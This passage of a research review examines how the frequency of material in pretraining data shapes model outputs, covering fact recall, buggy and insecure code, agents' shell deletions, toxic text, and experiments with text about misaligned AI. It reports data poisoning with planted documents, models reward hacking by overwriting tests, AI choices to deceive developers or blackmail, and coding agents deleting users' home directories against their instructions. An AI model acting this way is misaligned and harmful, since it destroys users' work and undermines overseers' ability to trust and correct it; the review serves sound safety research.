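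How well a model recalls a fact also depends on the wording of the prompt, even when the fact's count stays the same. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for the trivia task using phrases that were either more or less common in the pretraining text. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters answered 17% of the questions correctly with the common wording and 9% with the rare wording. OLMo-7B, another open model with searchable training text, answered 36% and 30% correctly. Differences in the facts' counts can't explain these gaps, because both sets of instructions were tested on the same facts, but the instructions may have differed in ways other than how common their phrases were.

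Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an effect of counts on models' internal representations. A model represents a word in its context as a vector, a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as a country and its largest city, a single linear operation (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) converts the vector for almost any subject into the vector for the right answer. Merullo and colleagues tested how well such an operation worked for 24 relations. In one test, they used the operation to alter a subject's vector, for instance so that the model would treat a trumpeter as a guitarist, and measured how often the model's answer changed accordingly.

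The answer changed as intended more than 90% of the time once a relation's subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. These thresholds were the same early and late in training, even though 1,000 occurrences made up a share of the text about fifty times larger at the first OLMo snapshot (41 billion tokens) than at the last (2 trillion). The count therefore mattered much more than the share for these relations.

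The threshold of 1,000 occurrences is an average over all the facts in a relation, some of which had much lower counts, so it is not the minimum for a model to know something. Recall also doesn't require a linear representation. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The linear operation worked for only 44% of them.

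Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate the counts from a model. When they used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers, their estimates were barely better than guessing the average count. A model's confidence in an answer is therefore a poor guide to how often the answer appeared in training. When they added measures of linear structure, about 70% of their estimates of how often an answer occurred were within a factor of ten of the true count. They had little success estimating how often a subject and its answer occurred together.

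### Thresholds, counts and shares

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found thresholds below which models learned almost no facts from short biographies of invented people. Each biography used varied sentence templates to give five facts, such as a birth date and an employer. They mixed the biographies with web text in different proportions and tested whether a model could complete each fact exactly.

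With 320,000 biographies and a model of 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the training text rose from 10% to 25%. It began to climb steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies and a model of 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero at 30% and about 80% at 40%. Accuracy rose in a similar step when the share stayed constant and the size of the model increased. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had thresholds too.

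Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still recalled almost nothing. Above a share of 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as one would expect if only the count mattered. As the share fell below 40%, the training needed grew exponentially or faster.

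Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. The argument can be put in a simplified form. Suppose a fact takes h bits to store, comes up in a share f of the model's predictions, and saves h bits of loss each time. Storing it then reduces the average loss by f × h bits, which is f for each bit of capacity. The model could instead use that capacity to predict the web text better. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M in proportion to M^(−a), where a is a positive constant, the gain from one more bit is proportional to M^(−a−1). The fact is worth storing only if

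f > c × M^(−a−1)

where c is another constant. When f is below this threshold, the best model of that size leaves the fact out, however many times it appears. A larger model has a lower threshold because its last bit of capacity does less for the web text. Gu and colleagues derived a power law of this kind and found that it fitted both their invented biographies and facts taken from Wikipedia.

In the formula, f is the frequency of a single fact, not of the whole collection. This suggests that a model could memorise more facts from a smaller collection if the collection's share of the text stayed the same. Gu and colleagues tested this by discarding some of the biographies at random while keeping that share fixed. Each remaining biography appeared more often, and the models memorised more biographies in total.

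The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues can be reconciled with these thresholds, even though their 250 planted documents were enough at 0.00016% of the training text and Gu and colleagues found shares of 20% too small. The planted documents all taught one association, whereas the biographies divided their share among hundreds of thousands of people. At a total share of 30%, each of the 320,000 biographies made up about 0.00009% of the text, and at 40%, each of the 1.28 million made up about 0.00003%. The planted association was therefore more frequent than any one biography that the models learned. It was probably also easier to store, since gibberish has no particular content to remember.

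The capacity argument may also explain why the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as models grew. In those experiments, the documents' share of the training data fell in proportion to model size. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the threshold falls faster than this share, so a count that is enough for a small model would also be enough for a larger one. This is an inference from two very different experiments, and it does not explain why the count had to be between 100 and 250.

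What a model learns therefore depends on the count, the share and the size of the model together. A small model may not learn something that appears 3,000 times if there is a lot of competing text, while a large model can learn something simple from a tiny share of the corpus. A larger model trained on a larger corpus may learn harmful material that a smaller one ignored, even if the count is unchanged and the share has fallen, so developers can't assume that a lower share means a lower risk. Gu and colleagues warn that small models can give little or no indication of what larger ones will learn from a small part of the data.

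### General rules

Some outputs depend on patterns that models apply to words of any frequency. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested this on three early models with pairs of sentences such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk". A model that has learned the grammar should give the correct sentence the higher probability. The researchers made 500 such comparisons for each noun in each of ten sentence patterns.

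The models did better with some nouns than with others, and the same nouns tended to be easy for different models. Frequency explained no more than 0.1% of this variation, even though the most common nouns were over 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Nouns that occurred about 100 times did no worse than nouns that occurred a million times. Yu and colleagues also added invented nouns to two of the models, which needed only a few example sentences to learn whether a noun was singular or plural.

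These tests measured which of two sentences a model prefers, not how often it writes either, so a model may still use a rare noun rarely. The results show that once a rare noun is in the text, the model handles its grammar as well as that of a common noun. Agreement between nouns and verbs occurs throughout the corpus, and the model can apply it to a noun that rarely appears there. Similarly, a deletion command with a new folder name does not appear in the corpus as an exact string, but the form of the command may be common.

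Models do not always start with such a rule. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed models as they learned to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, a family of open models, mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, but Brazil has about fifteen times the area. A model that picks the more frequent name will get this question wrong. At each training snapshot, the researchers tested how well they could predict the model's choices from the relative counts of the names, their order in the question, and the true values.

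In the first experiment, models with 163 million parameters were trained on 1.1 billion tokens, with different amounts of added text that stated the correct answers to comparisons between named items. When this text made up 0.1% of the total, the models began by choosing the more frequent name. This preference peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by step 1,000. The models then favoured whichever name came in a particular position, and from about step 2,500 they increasingly chose the right answer. With only 0.01% of such text, or none, they never learned to compare. With 1%, they went directly from choosing by frequency to choosing correctly.

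Chan and colleagues tested whether the uneven frequencies in the corpus caused the early preference by selecting training text that mentioned the countries about equally often. The preference became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. The experiment did not control for the change in subject matter that comes with selecting different text, but the result is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation in a finished model.

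OLMo-2 models, which trained only on ordinary text, went through the same stages in the same order. At the earliest available snapshot of the largest, 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned to compare the areas of countries, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models did not.

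Frequency still had some influence after models learned the rule. The small models trained on naturally uneven text were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. This gap narrowed during training but was still present late in training.

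## Do models write commands and faulty code as often as they saw them?

Researchers can compare training data with model output more closely for code than for most prose. A bug fix leaves two versions of the same line, and researchers can look for each in the training data and in the model's output. If models wrote each version as often as it appeared in the training data, they would write the fix more often than the bug wherever the fix was more common.

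### Bugs and their fixes

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Model See, Model Do?*, using 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug was a single faulty statement that a programmer later corrected, for instance by changing a variable name. The main models were three sizes of StarCoder2 (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters), which were trained on Stack-v2, a public collection of code. Two other small models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, were trained on Stack-v2 and other data.

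Stack-v2 is 68 terabytes, so the researchers searched a compact index of it. The index divides every file into blocks of 50 characters and stores a fingerprint of each block. A passage of at least 99 characters must contain one whole block, wherever the blocks begin, so the researchers padded shorter statements to that length with surrounding code. About one lookup in 1,000 gives a false match.

| What Stack-v2 contained | Pairs | Share of pairs | Average number of commits (saved changes to the project) before the fix |
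|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

The corpus therefore contained the fix for 4,504 pairs and the bug for 3,278. The researchers gave each model the code that came before the statement, sampled five continuations at temperature 0.8, and checked whether any matched the bug or the fix exactly.

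In all four groups, the models produced the bug alone for more pairs than the fix alone, even when the corpus contained only the fix. They wrote bugs most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. A fix in the corpus had a much weaker effect. When the corpus contained only the fix, StarCoder2 wrote fixes modestly more often, and SmolLM3 barely more often. The three sizes of StarCoder2 gave similar results.

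The models write a bug more often when it appears in the corpus, as we would expect from the argument from rarity. But they also prefer bugs to fixes overall, even though fixes were more common in the corpus. Much of this preference probably comes from how the test cases were chosen. The test uses only lines that a programmer first got wrong. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier count of about one such bug per 1,600 lines of code. A model that continued code exactly as programmers do would therefore repeat many of their mistakes on this test but write very few such bugs in ordinary use.

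The comparison between the four groups also does not isolate the effect of the corpus. Bugs had survived more than twice as many commits, on average, when Stack-v2 contained only the bug as when it contained only the fix. A long-lived bug has more time to spread into copies of a project. It is probably also harder to notice, and a model may assign a high probability to a line that looks right to human reviewers, whether or not the line was in its training data. Models could therefore be producing some of the extra bugs in the bug-only group because those bugs look plausible.

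Another limit is that the index shows whether a passage is in the corpus, but not reliably how many times. Some snippets had dozens or even hundreds of copies, so a pair in the group with both versions might have 200 copies of the bug and one of the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite research which found that 17% of the files in Stack-v2 are outdated copies, and that about 17% of the newer versions fix a bug. On those figures, roughly 3% of the files contain a bug that someone had already fixed elsewhere. The index can also match a block that includes most of a statement but misses the few characters where the bug and the fix differ, which would wrongly place a pair in the group with both versions.

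The results also vary with the type of bug. When the error was a wrong number, Mellum's token probabilities (averaged by the geometric mean) favoured the fix in 87 of 118 pairs where the corpus contained only the fix, and the bug in 102 of 158 pairs where it contained only the bug. Often no rule determines a number such as a time limit, so a model may have to rely mostly on what it has memorised. For errors in a unary operator, such as a missing "not", Mellum favoured the bug in 18 of 23 pairs even though the corpus contained only the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the buggy pattern may be much more common in code generally. Most conditions in programs contain no "not", so leaving it out is the likelier continuation unless the model works out that the program needs it. In that case, how often the particular line appeared in the corpus matters less than how often the pattern appears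 in similar contexts. This explanation is tentative because the result rests on only 23 pairs.

### Why some scores favoured the fix

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also scored the buggy and fixed versions of each line without sampling, using the models' token probabilities. One score, the lowest token probability in the line, favoured the fix in 68% to 79% of pairs in every group. They conclude that the model in some sense contains the information that the fix should be more probable, although sampling can still produce the bug.

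A simpler explanation is that the lowest token probability does not measure how likely a model is to write the line. That likelihood is the product of all the token probabilities, apart from any adjustments made in decoding. Suppose the fix has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, while the bug has three tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.3. The lowest probability is higher for the fix (0.5) than for the bug (0.3), but the model would write the fix about 6% of the time and the bug about 26% of the time.

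The lowest probability favoured the fix more often when the corpus contained only the bug (77% to 79% of pairs) than when it contained only the fix (68% to 72%). The opposite would be expected if this score measured what models had learned from these lines, which is another reason to doubt it. The geometric mean, which takes every token into account, did show the expected pattern. It favoured the fix in 54% to 64% of pairs when the corpus contained only the fix and in 44% to 47% when it contained only the bug.

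Even the geometric mean can give a different result from sampling, because it corrects for length and sampling doesn't. Fixes were longer than bugs on average. At a probability of 90% per token, a model completes a ten-token line 35% of the time and a twelve-token line 28% of the time. To find out which version a model will write, a developer should therefore use the probability of the whole line or sample from the model many times.

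### Earlier results on the same bugs

Older models repeated the same bugs. Jesse and colleagues gave nine models the code before each of the 16,899 statements. The largest version of Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the early coding assistant Copilot, wrote the known bug 4,452 times, the known fix 2,267 times, and something else the rest of the time. In all three model families, larger models wrote fewer bugs per fix. The ratio fell most in CodeGen, from 1.94 at 350 million parameters to 1.30 at 16 billion. Jesse and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they could not tell which bugs the models had seen.

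Both studies required an exact match, which misses any fix that a model words differently. Jesse and colleagues checked 401 of Codex's unmatched outputs by hand and found that about 5% were fixes, 3% were bugs and 90% were simply wrong. If those shares hold for all the unmatched outputs, the totals rise to about 4,800 bugs and 2,750 fixes, so exact matching exaggerated the imbalance only slightly.

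A comment in the prompt had a far larger effect. When the researchers inserted an automatically written comment that described the correct code, Codex produced 5,149 fixes, more than twice as many as before, and 5,329 bugs. Such a comment partly reveals the answer. But a comment based on the buggy code also raised Codex's fixes, to 3,880, and reduced its ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.56, although the same kind of comment made the ratio worse in the other two model families. The training data did not change between these tests, so counting the bugs and fixes in it could not have predicted these differences.

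### Vulnerable code

Early studies of Copilot found that it reproduced security flaws from its training data. According to Jesse and colleagues, the researchers behind these studies blamed Copilot's training as a language model, which favours the most likely continuation, whether or not it is secure. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on AI and code, also describes insecure patterns passing from training data into output.

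Recent measurements of these flaws give rates far above one in 1,600. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that, across seven models given 500 prompts each, the share of vulnerable outputs ranged from 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62% for GPT-4o. The share was 87% on tasks involving integer arithmetic, where a result can exceed the largest number the program can store. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of at least 73% for seven older tools on 81 Python prompts. Those prompts cover 12 of the 25 weaknesses on a standard list of the most serious ones, so they concentrate on tasks where flaws are easy to introduce. The rates describe such tasks rather than all the code that models write, just as the bug collection covers only the lines where programmers made mistakes.

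To tell whether models write flaws as often as they saw them, researchers would need to know how common the same flaws were in the training code for the same tasks. The nearest substitute is a comparison with human programmers. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites several studies in which code from models had more security problems than code written by people. If the human code was typical of the training data, the models wrote flaws more often than they saw them. But the human code may have been more carefully written than the code in an average public repository.

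The same paper cites evidence that models writing C code often leave out defensive checks, such as a test that a program is not reading past the end of a list. Searching for dangerous strings cannot find this flaw, because the flaw is a missing line. Writers similarly leave precautions unmentioned when everyone takes them, but a precaution missing from a program has direct consequences.

Newer models don't reliably write more secure code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases of each family. They looked for code that passes functional tests but fails security tests. Compact models usually wrote less secure code than the flagship models of the same family. The researchers advise developers not to assume that an upgrade or a proprietary model will be more secure, and to repeat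 their security checks whenever they change models. Better performance on ordinary programming tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped writing a particular kind of flaw.

Wu and colleagues report that repeatedly asking a model to refine its code can add vulnerabilities. A rate measured on first drafts may therefore be too low for code that the model has revised several times.

### Libraries and outdated calls

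Programmers can often choose between several libraries (collections of ready-made code) that do the same job. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models consistently chose well-established libraries over newer ones that were gaining popularity. They also strongly preferred Python, even for tasks it was poorly suited to. Both preferences are in the direction that corpus frequency predicts. But the study measured the popularity of underused libraries by their user-given stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rather than by how often they appeared in the training data. It therefore can't show whether models choose libraries in proportion to their frequency in that data or choose the most common one more often than its frequency would predict.

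If 95% of programs in the corpus use one library and 5% use another, a model that matches the corpus will use the second in one program out of 20. A model that exaggerates the difference may almost never use it. The corpus count would then overstate how often the model picks the rare option, whether that option is the safe one or the dangerous one.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models favoured particular cloud providers and sometimes replaced the services in a user's existing code without being asked.

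Outdated functions show more clearly how the context controls the rate. When the maintainers of a library replace a function, they often mark the old one as deprecated to tell programmers to stop using it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) had models complete functions taken from real programs. The models' rate of deprecated calls was between 70% and 90% when the original function came from outdated code, and between 9% and 18% when it came from up-to-date code.

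Each model was trained on one corpus, so the count of each deprecated call was fixed, but the rate at which the model produced deprecated calls differed at least fourfold between the two kinds of code. A company that maintains old software should therefore expect many more deprecated calls than a company starting a new project with the same model. These models are now old, and later ones have probably trained on more code that uses the replacements, so the percentages may have changed. The rate is still likely to depend on context, because a model that predicts code well must continue an old program in an old style.

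### Shell commands

AI agents, systems in which a model issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, often delete files. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 as it attempted 15,389 tasks in isolated test environments. They adapted the tasks from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Of the 153,496 commands they classed as actions, such as writing files or running programs, 4,550 (3.0%) were *rm*, the standard command for removing files. That is about one removal for every three or four tasks.

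This figure does not measure how often the agent did damage, because it does not distinguish files that someone needed from the temporary files, old builds and failed attempts that programmers routinely remove. Some common commands also do different things depending on how the agent uses them. In the same records, *cat* appeared 88,208 times. It displayed a file in 43,330 cases and wrote one in the other 44,878, which can mean replacing the file's previous contents.

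In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 39,136 commands from an agent's successful runs and concluded that a command's name alone does not determine what it does. To classify *cat* or *python3*, they had to look at the arguments, where the output went and the contents of any script. Their software still could not fully recover commands that a script assembles while running. A Python program can delete a folder without "rm" appearing in the command line, and Python accounted for about a fifth of the actions that Yang and colleagues counted.

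Even the full text of a deletion command may not be enough to determine whether running it would be harmful. The command *rm -rf build* removes a folder called "build" and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. The folder might contain files that the computer can recreate in a minute, or it might contain the only copy of someone's work. The harm depends on what is in the folder and what the user wanted, and a training document that includes the command will rarely record either.

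The rate of harmful deletion is the rate of deletion multiplied by the share of deletions that remove the wrong thing. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 4,550 removals had been a mistake, or four or five in total. If a change to the model made mistakes ten times as common, there would be about 45, but the number of *rm* commands could still be 4,550, and a search for the string would show no difference. In the invented example of the maintenance assistant, every appearance of the command counted as destructive. Real deletion commands are common but rarely remove the wrong thing, so counting them in the corpus doesn't measure how often harmful deletion occurs.

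It is easier to measure how often an agent checks before acting than how often it makes a mistake. Yang and colleagues calculated the share of actions for which the agent had first looked at the affected file or folder, or at one directly related to it. On the same set of successfully completed tasks, this share was 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most actions create files or run programs, so a low share does not mean that an agent deletes carelessly. When the researchers told Claude to inspect the relevant files first, its share rose to 6.6%, and its success rate on the full set of tasks rose from 89% to 95%. So an instruction can make a precaution more common even if that precaution was rare in the training text.

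### When the wrong files disappear

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists reports from users of coding agents who lost data. Several concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the agent was cleaning up packages in an old project and added a slash to an *rm -rf* command, which deleted the user's home directory. Another user lost a home directory because the command included a tilde, which stands for that directory. These may be examples of the garbled text to which models assign too much probability, but it is unclear from the reports whether the extra characters were random slips or part of a mistaken plan.

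A third user asked the agent to remove a directory only if it was empty. The agent ran *rm -rf* on a directory that still contained files, which turned out to be unique. The standard command *rmdir* would have failed, because it removes only empty directories. Both commands are ordinary, and neither would stand out in a search of the corpus for dangerous material. The deletion was harmful because it violated the condition in the user's request.

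Human approval did not always prevent deletions. One user reported approving every deletion without reading the prompts as the agent repeatedly deleted configuration files. All these reports come from the users themselves, and there is no record of how many similar sessions ended without a loss, so they show that such deletions can happen but not how often.

Yang and colleagues counted an agent's commands but did not compare them with a pretraining corpus. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched a corpus but looked only at lines of Java. Comparing an agent's commands with its pretraining data would require a capable agent whose training data is public, and few exist. In October 2025, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that only two of the 50 best models on a coding benchmark had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. Researchers would also need to run the agent in a test environment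 that records which files each command removed, and decide whether the user had wanted to keep each one.

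## What happens when a harmful behaviour is made more or less common in the pretraining data?

To test whether pretraining data causes a behaviour, researchers can train two models in the same way on data that differ only in how much of the behaviour they contain. If the models differ by more than two runs on identical data would, the data must be the cause. Finding the same bugs in a corpus and in a model's output does not show this, because the model may write a bug just because it looks correct.

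Pretraining is expensive, so the models in these experiments are usually small, and researchers often train only one per condition, which makes small effects hard to tell from chance. Adding or removing text that shows a behaviour also changes the mix of styles and subjects in the data, which makes the effect of the behaviour itself harder to isolate. But the experiments test the argument from rarity directly, because if the rate of a behaviour were proportional to its corpus frequency, removing all the relevant text would bring the rate to zero.

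### Toxic text

Developers commonly filter toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, out of pretraining data so that models will write less of it. In 2020, Gehman and others published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages designed to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2, which became a popular test of such measures. But Longpre and others reported in 2023 that filtering made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. In the same year, Korbak and others instead left undesirable text in the corpus and marked it with control tokens, so that a model could learn to tell it apart from the rest.

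Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to pretraining data in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of C4, the filtered web collection. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions, until the posts made up as much as 25% of the text. They trained two models on each mixture. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. An automatic rating service scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100, so the results are toxicity scores rather than measures of how often the models produced toxic text.

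The researchers also tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic, including prompting for respectful output, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it generates text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan text | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan text | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan text |
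|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| Prompt | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| DPO | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, as the argument from rarity predicts. Under each treatment it was less toxic, although only by one or two points after supervised fine-tuning.

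The untreated model's toxicity rose far less than the amount of toxic text in its training data. Mendu and colleagues labelled about 2% of C4's pages toxic, so making 4chan posts 10% of the corpus gave the model roughly six times as much toxic text. Its score rose by only a fifth on ToxiGen and by half on RealToxicityPrompts.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. When toxic text is rare in the corpus, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs the concepts that share its direction. More toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction, which later interventions can suppress with less damage. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers reading the model's activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately,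 on average, when a quarter of the corpus was 4chan text. This difference is small, but more of the model's components also became specialised in detecting toxicity.

Steering also makes the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the toxicity scores don't measure. Strong steering raised the loss on this text from 2.62 to 3.23 nats in the 4chan model, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. It is therefore fairer to compare the models at similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 14 on RealToxicityPrompts, about the same as the clean model with strong steering (a loss of 2.88 and a score of 13). On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still clearly less toxic, scoring 8 against the clean model's 20. The DPO result does not have this problem, because the losses were nearly equal (2.71 and 2.73).

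The benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up about 10% to 15% of the corpus, and it shrank as that share rose further. Nobody knows what share would be best for a larger model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. They also tested whether the 4chan model was harder to attack with adversarial prompts. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts, compared with 46% for the clean model. This difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

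### Text about AI systems that misbehave

Web text contains a great deal about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, in fiction and in safety research. A model acting as an AI assistant might draw on this text to predict what an AI would do. This idea is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

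All the models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's synthetic documents, the AI systems took misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers, and in the other's they took aligned actions. The documents included mock news articles, research papers and film plots.

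The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents to match each of 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503. They tested the models before and after post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations followed by DPO. The figures below are the shares of misaligned choices. The post-training figures come from tests in which the model was told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

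| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions | After post-training, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Each question supplies the misaligned action and makes it attractive, so a model can choose an action it would never have produced on its own. These percentages therefore don't measure how often a model misbehaves spontaneously. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 51% for the model with added misalignment text could mean that it predicts AI systems will misbehave about half the time, or that it makes no consistent prediction about what they do.

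In the base models, changing the pretraining text changed behaviour, but unevenly. Adding misalignment text raised misaligned choices by six points on matched questions but did not raise them on unmatched ones. Adding alignment text cut them by about four fifths on matched questions and by slightly more on unmatched ones. Removing nearly all discussion of AI reduced them by less than half, so most of the behaviour didn't depend on that text. A model can presumably work out from stories about people why someone might lie to avoid being replaced. Technical knowledge is harder to infer this way, and Tice and colleagues cite research in which filtering left models ignorant of particular technical subjects.

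The filter removed both favourable and unfavourable discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show what removing only the unfavourable discussion would do. In many of the alignment documents, an AI considers a misaligned action and then rejects it, so adding them also added descriptions of misbehaviour. Someone counting such descriptions would have found more in this corpus than in the unfiltered one, and might have expected the model to behave worse.

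After post-training, the alignment-text model still made far fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one (9% against 34%). But the post-training data dealt mainly with toxic content and misuse, so the gap might be smaller if a developer trained against deception and power-seeking. The misalignment-text model went from the highest share of misaligned choices to the second lowest. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for toxicity, that a bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

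### A repetition with a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes repeating this experiment with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the alignment documents and another on the same amount of the misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, without safety training.

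On the two-answer questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The order did not hold in seven tests of chat behaviour, where the models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the one trained on neither. The model trained on misalignment documents did better than the one trained on alignment documents on a test that poses dilemmas about human well-being, but worse on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

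OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in the story behaved. The repeat experiment used far less synthetic text than the 5.5 billion tokens in the original and added it only after pretraining, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from including such text throughout pretraining. But it does show that a change in answers to two-choice questions is poor evidence of a change in an agent's behaviour.

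### Descriptions without demonstrations

The synthetic documents in these experiments show AI systems choosing and acting. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary results on documents that only discuss a behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as often doing this and another described it as never doing so, but neither set contained an example of a model doing it.

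The researchers continued training several Anthropic base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating. This test measured what the models wrote, so its results are generation rates, unlike those from the two-answer questions.

| Model | No documents | "Claude often reward hacks" | "Claude never reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, from an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
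| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two smaller models each showed no effect from one of the document sets. The criteria for cheating were also loose, and an innocent answer could meet some of them by using pretentious language. A stricter test gave the models coding problems and the code used to grade them, which had a flaw that let a submission overwrite the tests. Baseline Haiku attempted this in 0.02% of cases. The rate was 0.09% after training on documents that described Claude as a reward hacker, and 0.01% after training on the opposite set. This is one of the few measurements of how training text affects a very rare behaviour. Descriptions alone made the behaviour more than four times as common, though it remained below one case in 1,000.

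Those figures come from models that had reinforcement learning only for correct formatting. More realistic post-training reduced test overwriting to zero or within the margin of error of zero, but it didn't necessarily remove what the models had learned. In another experiment, models that showed very little reward-seeking after supervised fine-tuning went through reinforcement learning in a setting that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about Claude as a reward hacker reasoned about maximising reward substantially more often than the others.

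Documents that demonstrate a behaviour seem to have a stronger effect than documents that only describe it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained base models on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on worked examples that covered five of its seven clauses. On the other two clauses, a model with 110 billion parameters followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that was not trained on the documents. Replacing the documents that demonstrated these two clauses with the same amount of pure description made the improvement smaller, both for this model and for one with 27 billion parameters.

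A small share of contrary examples could also outweigh the documents. In another version of the experiment, the larger model trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the cheapest crew was chosen over the one the charter pointed to, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Most of the conditions used a single training run, but the drop is very large and similar ones appeared in other models.

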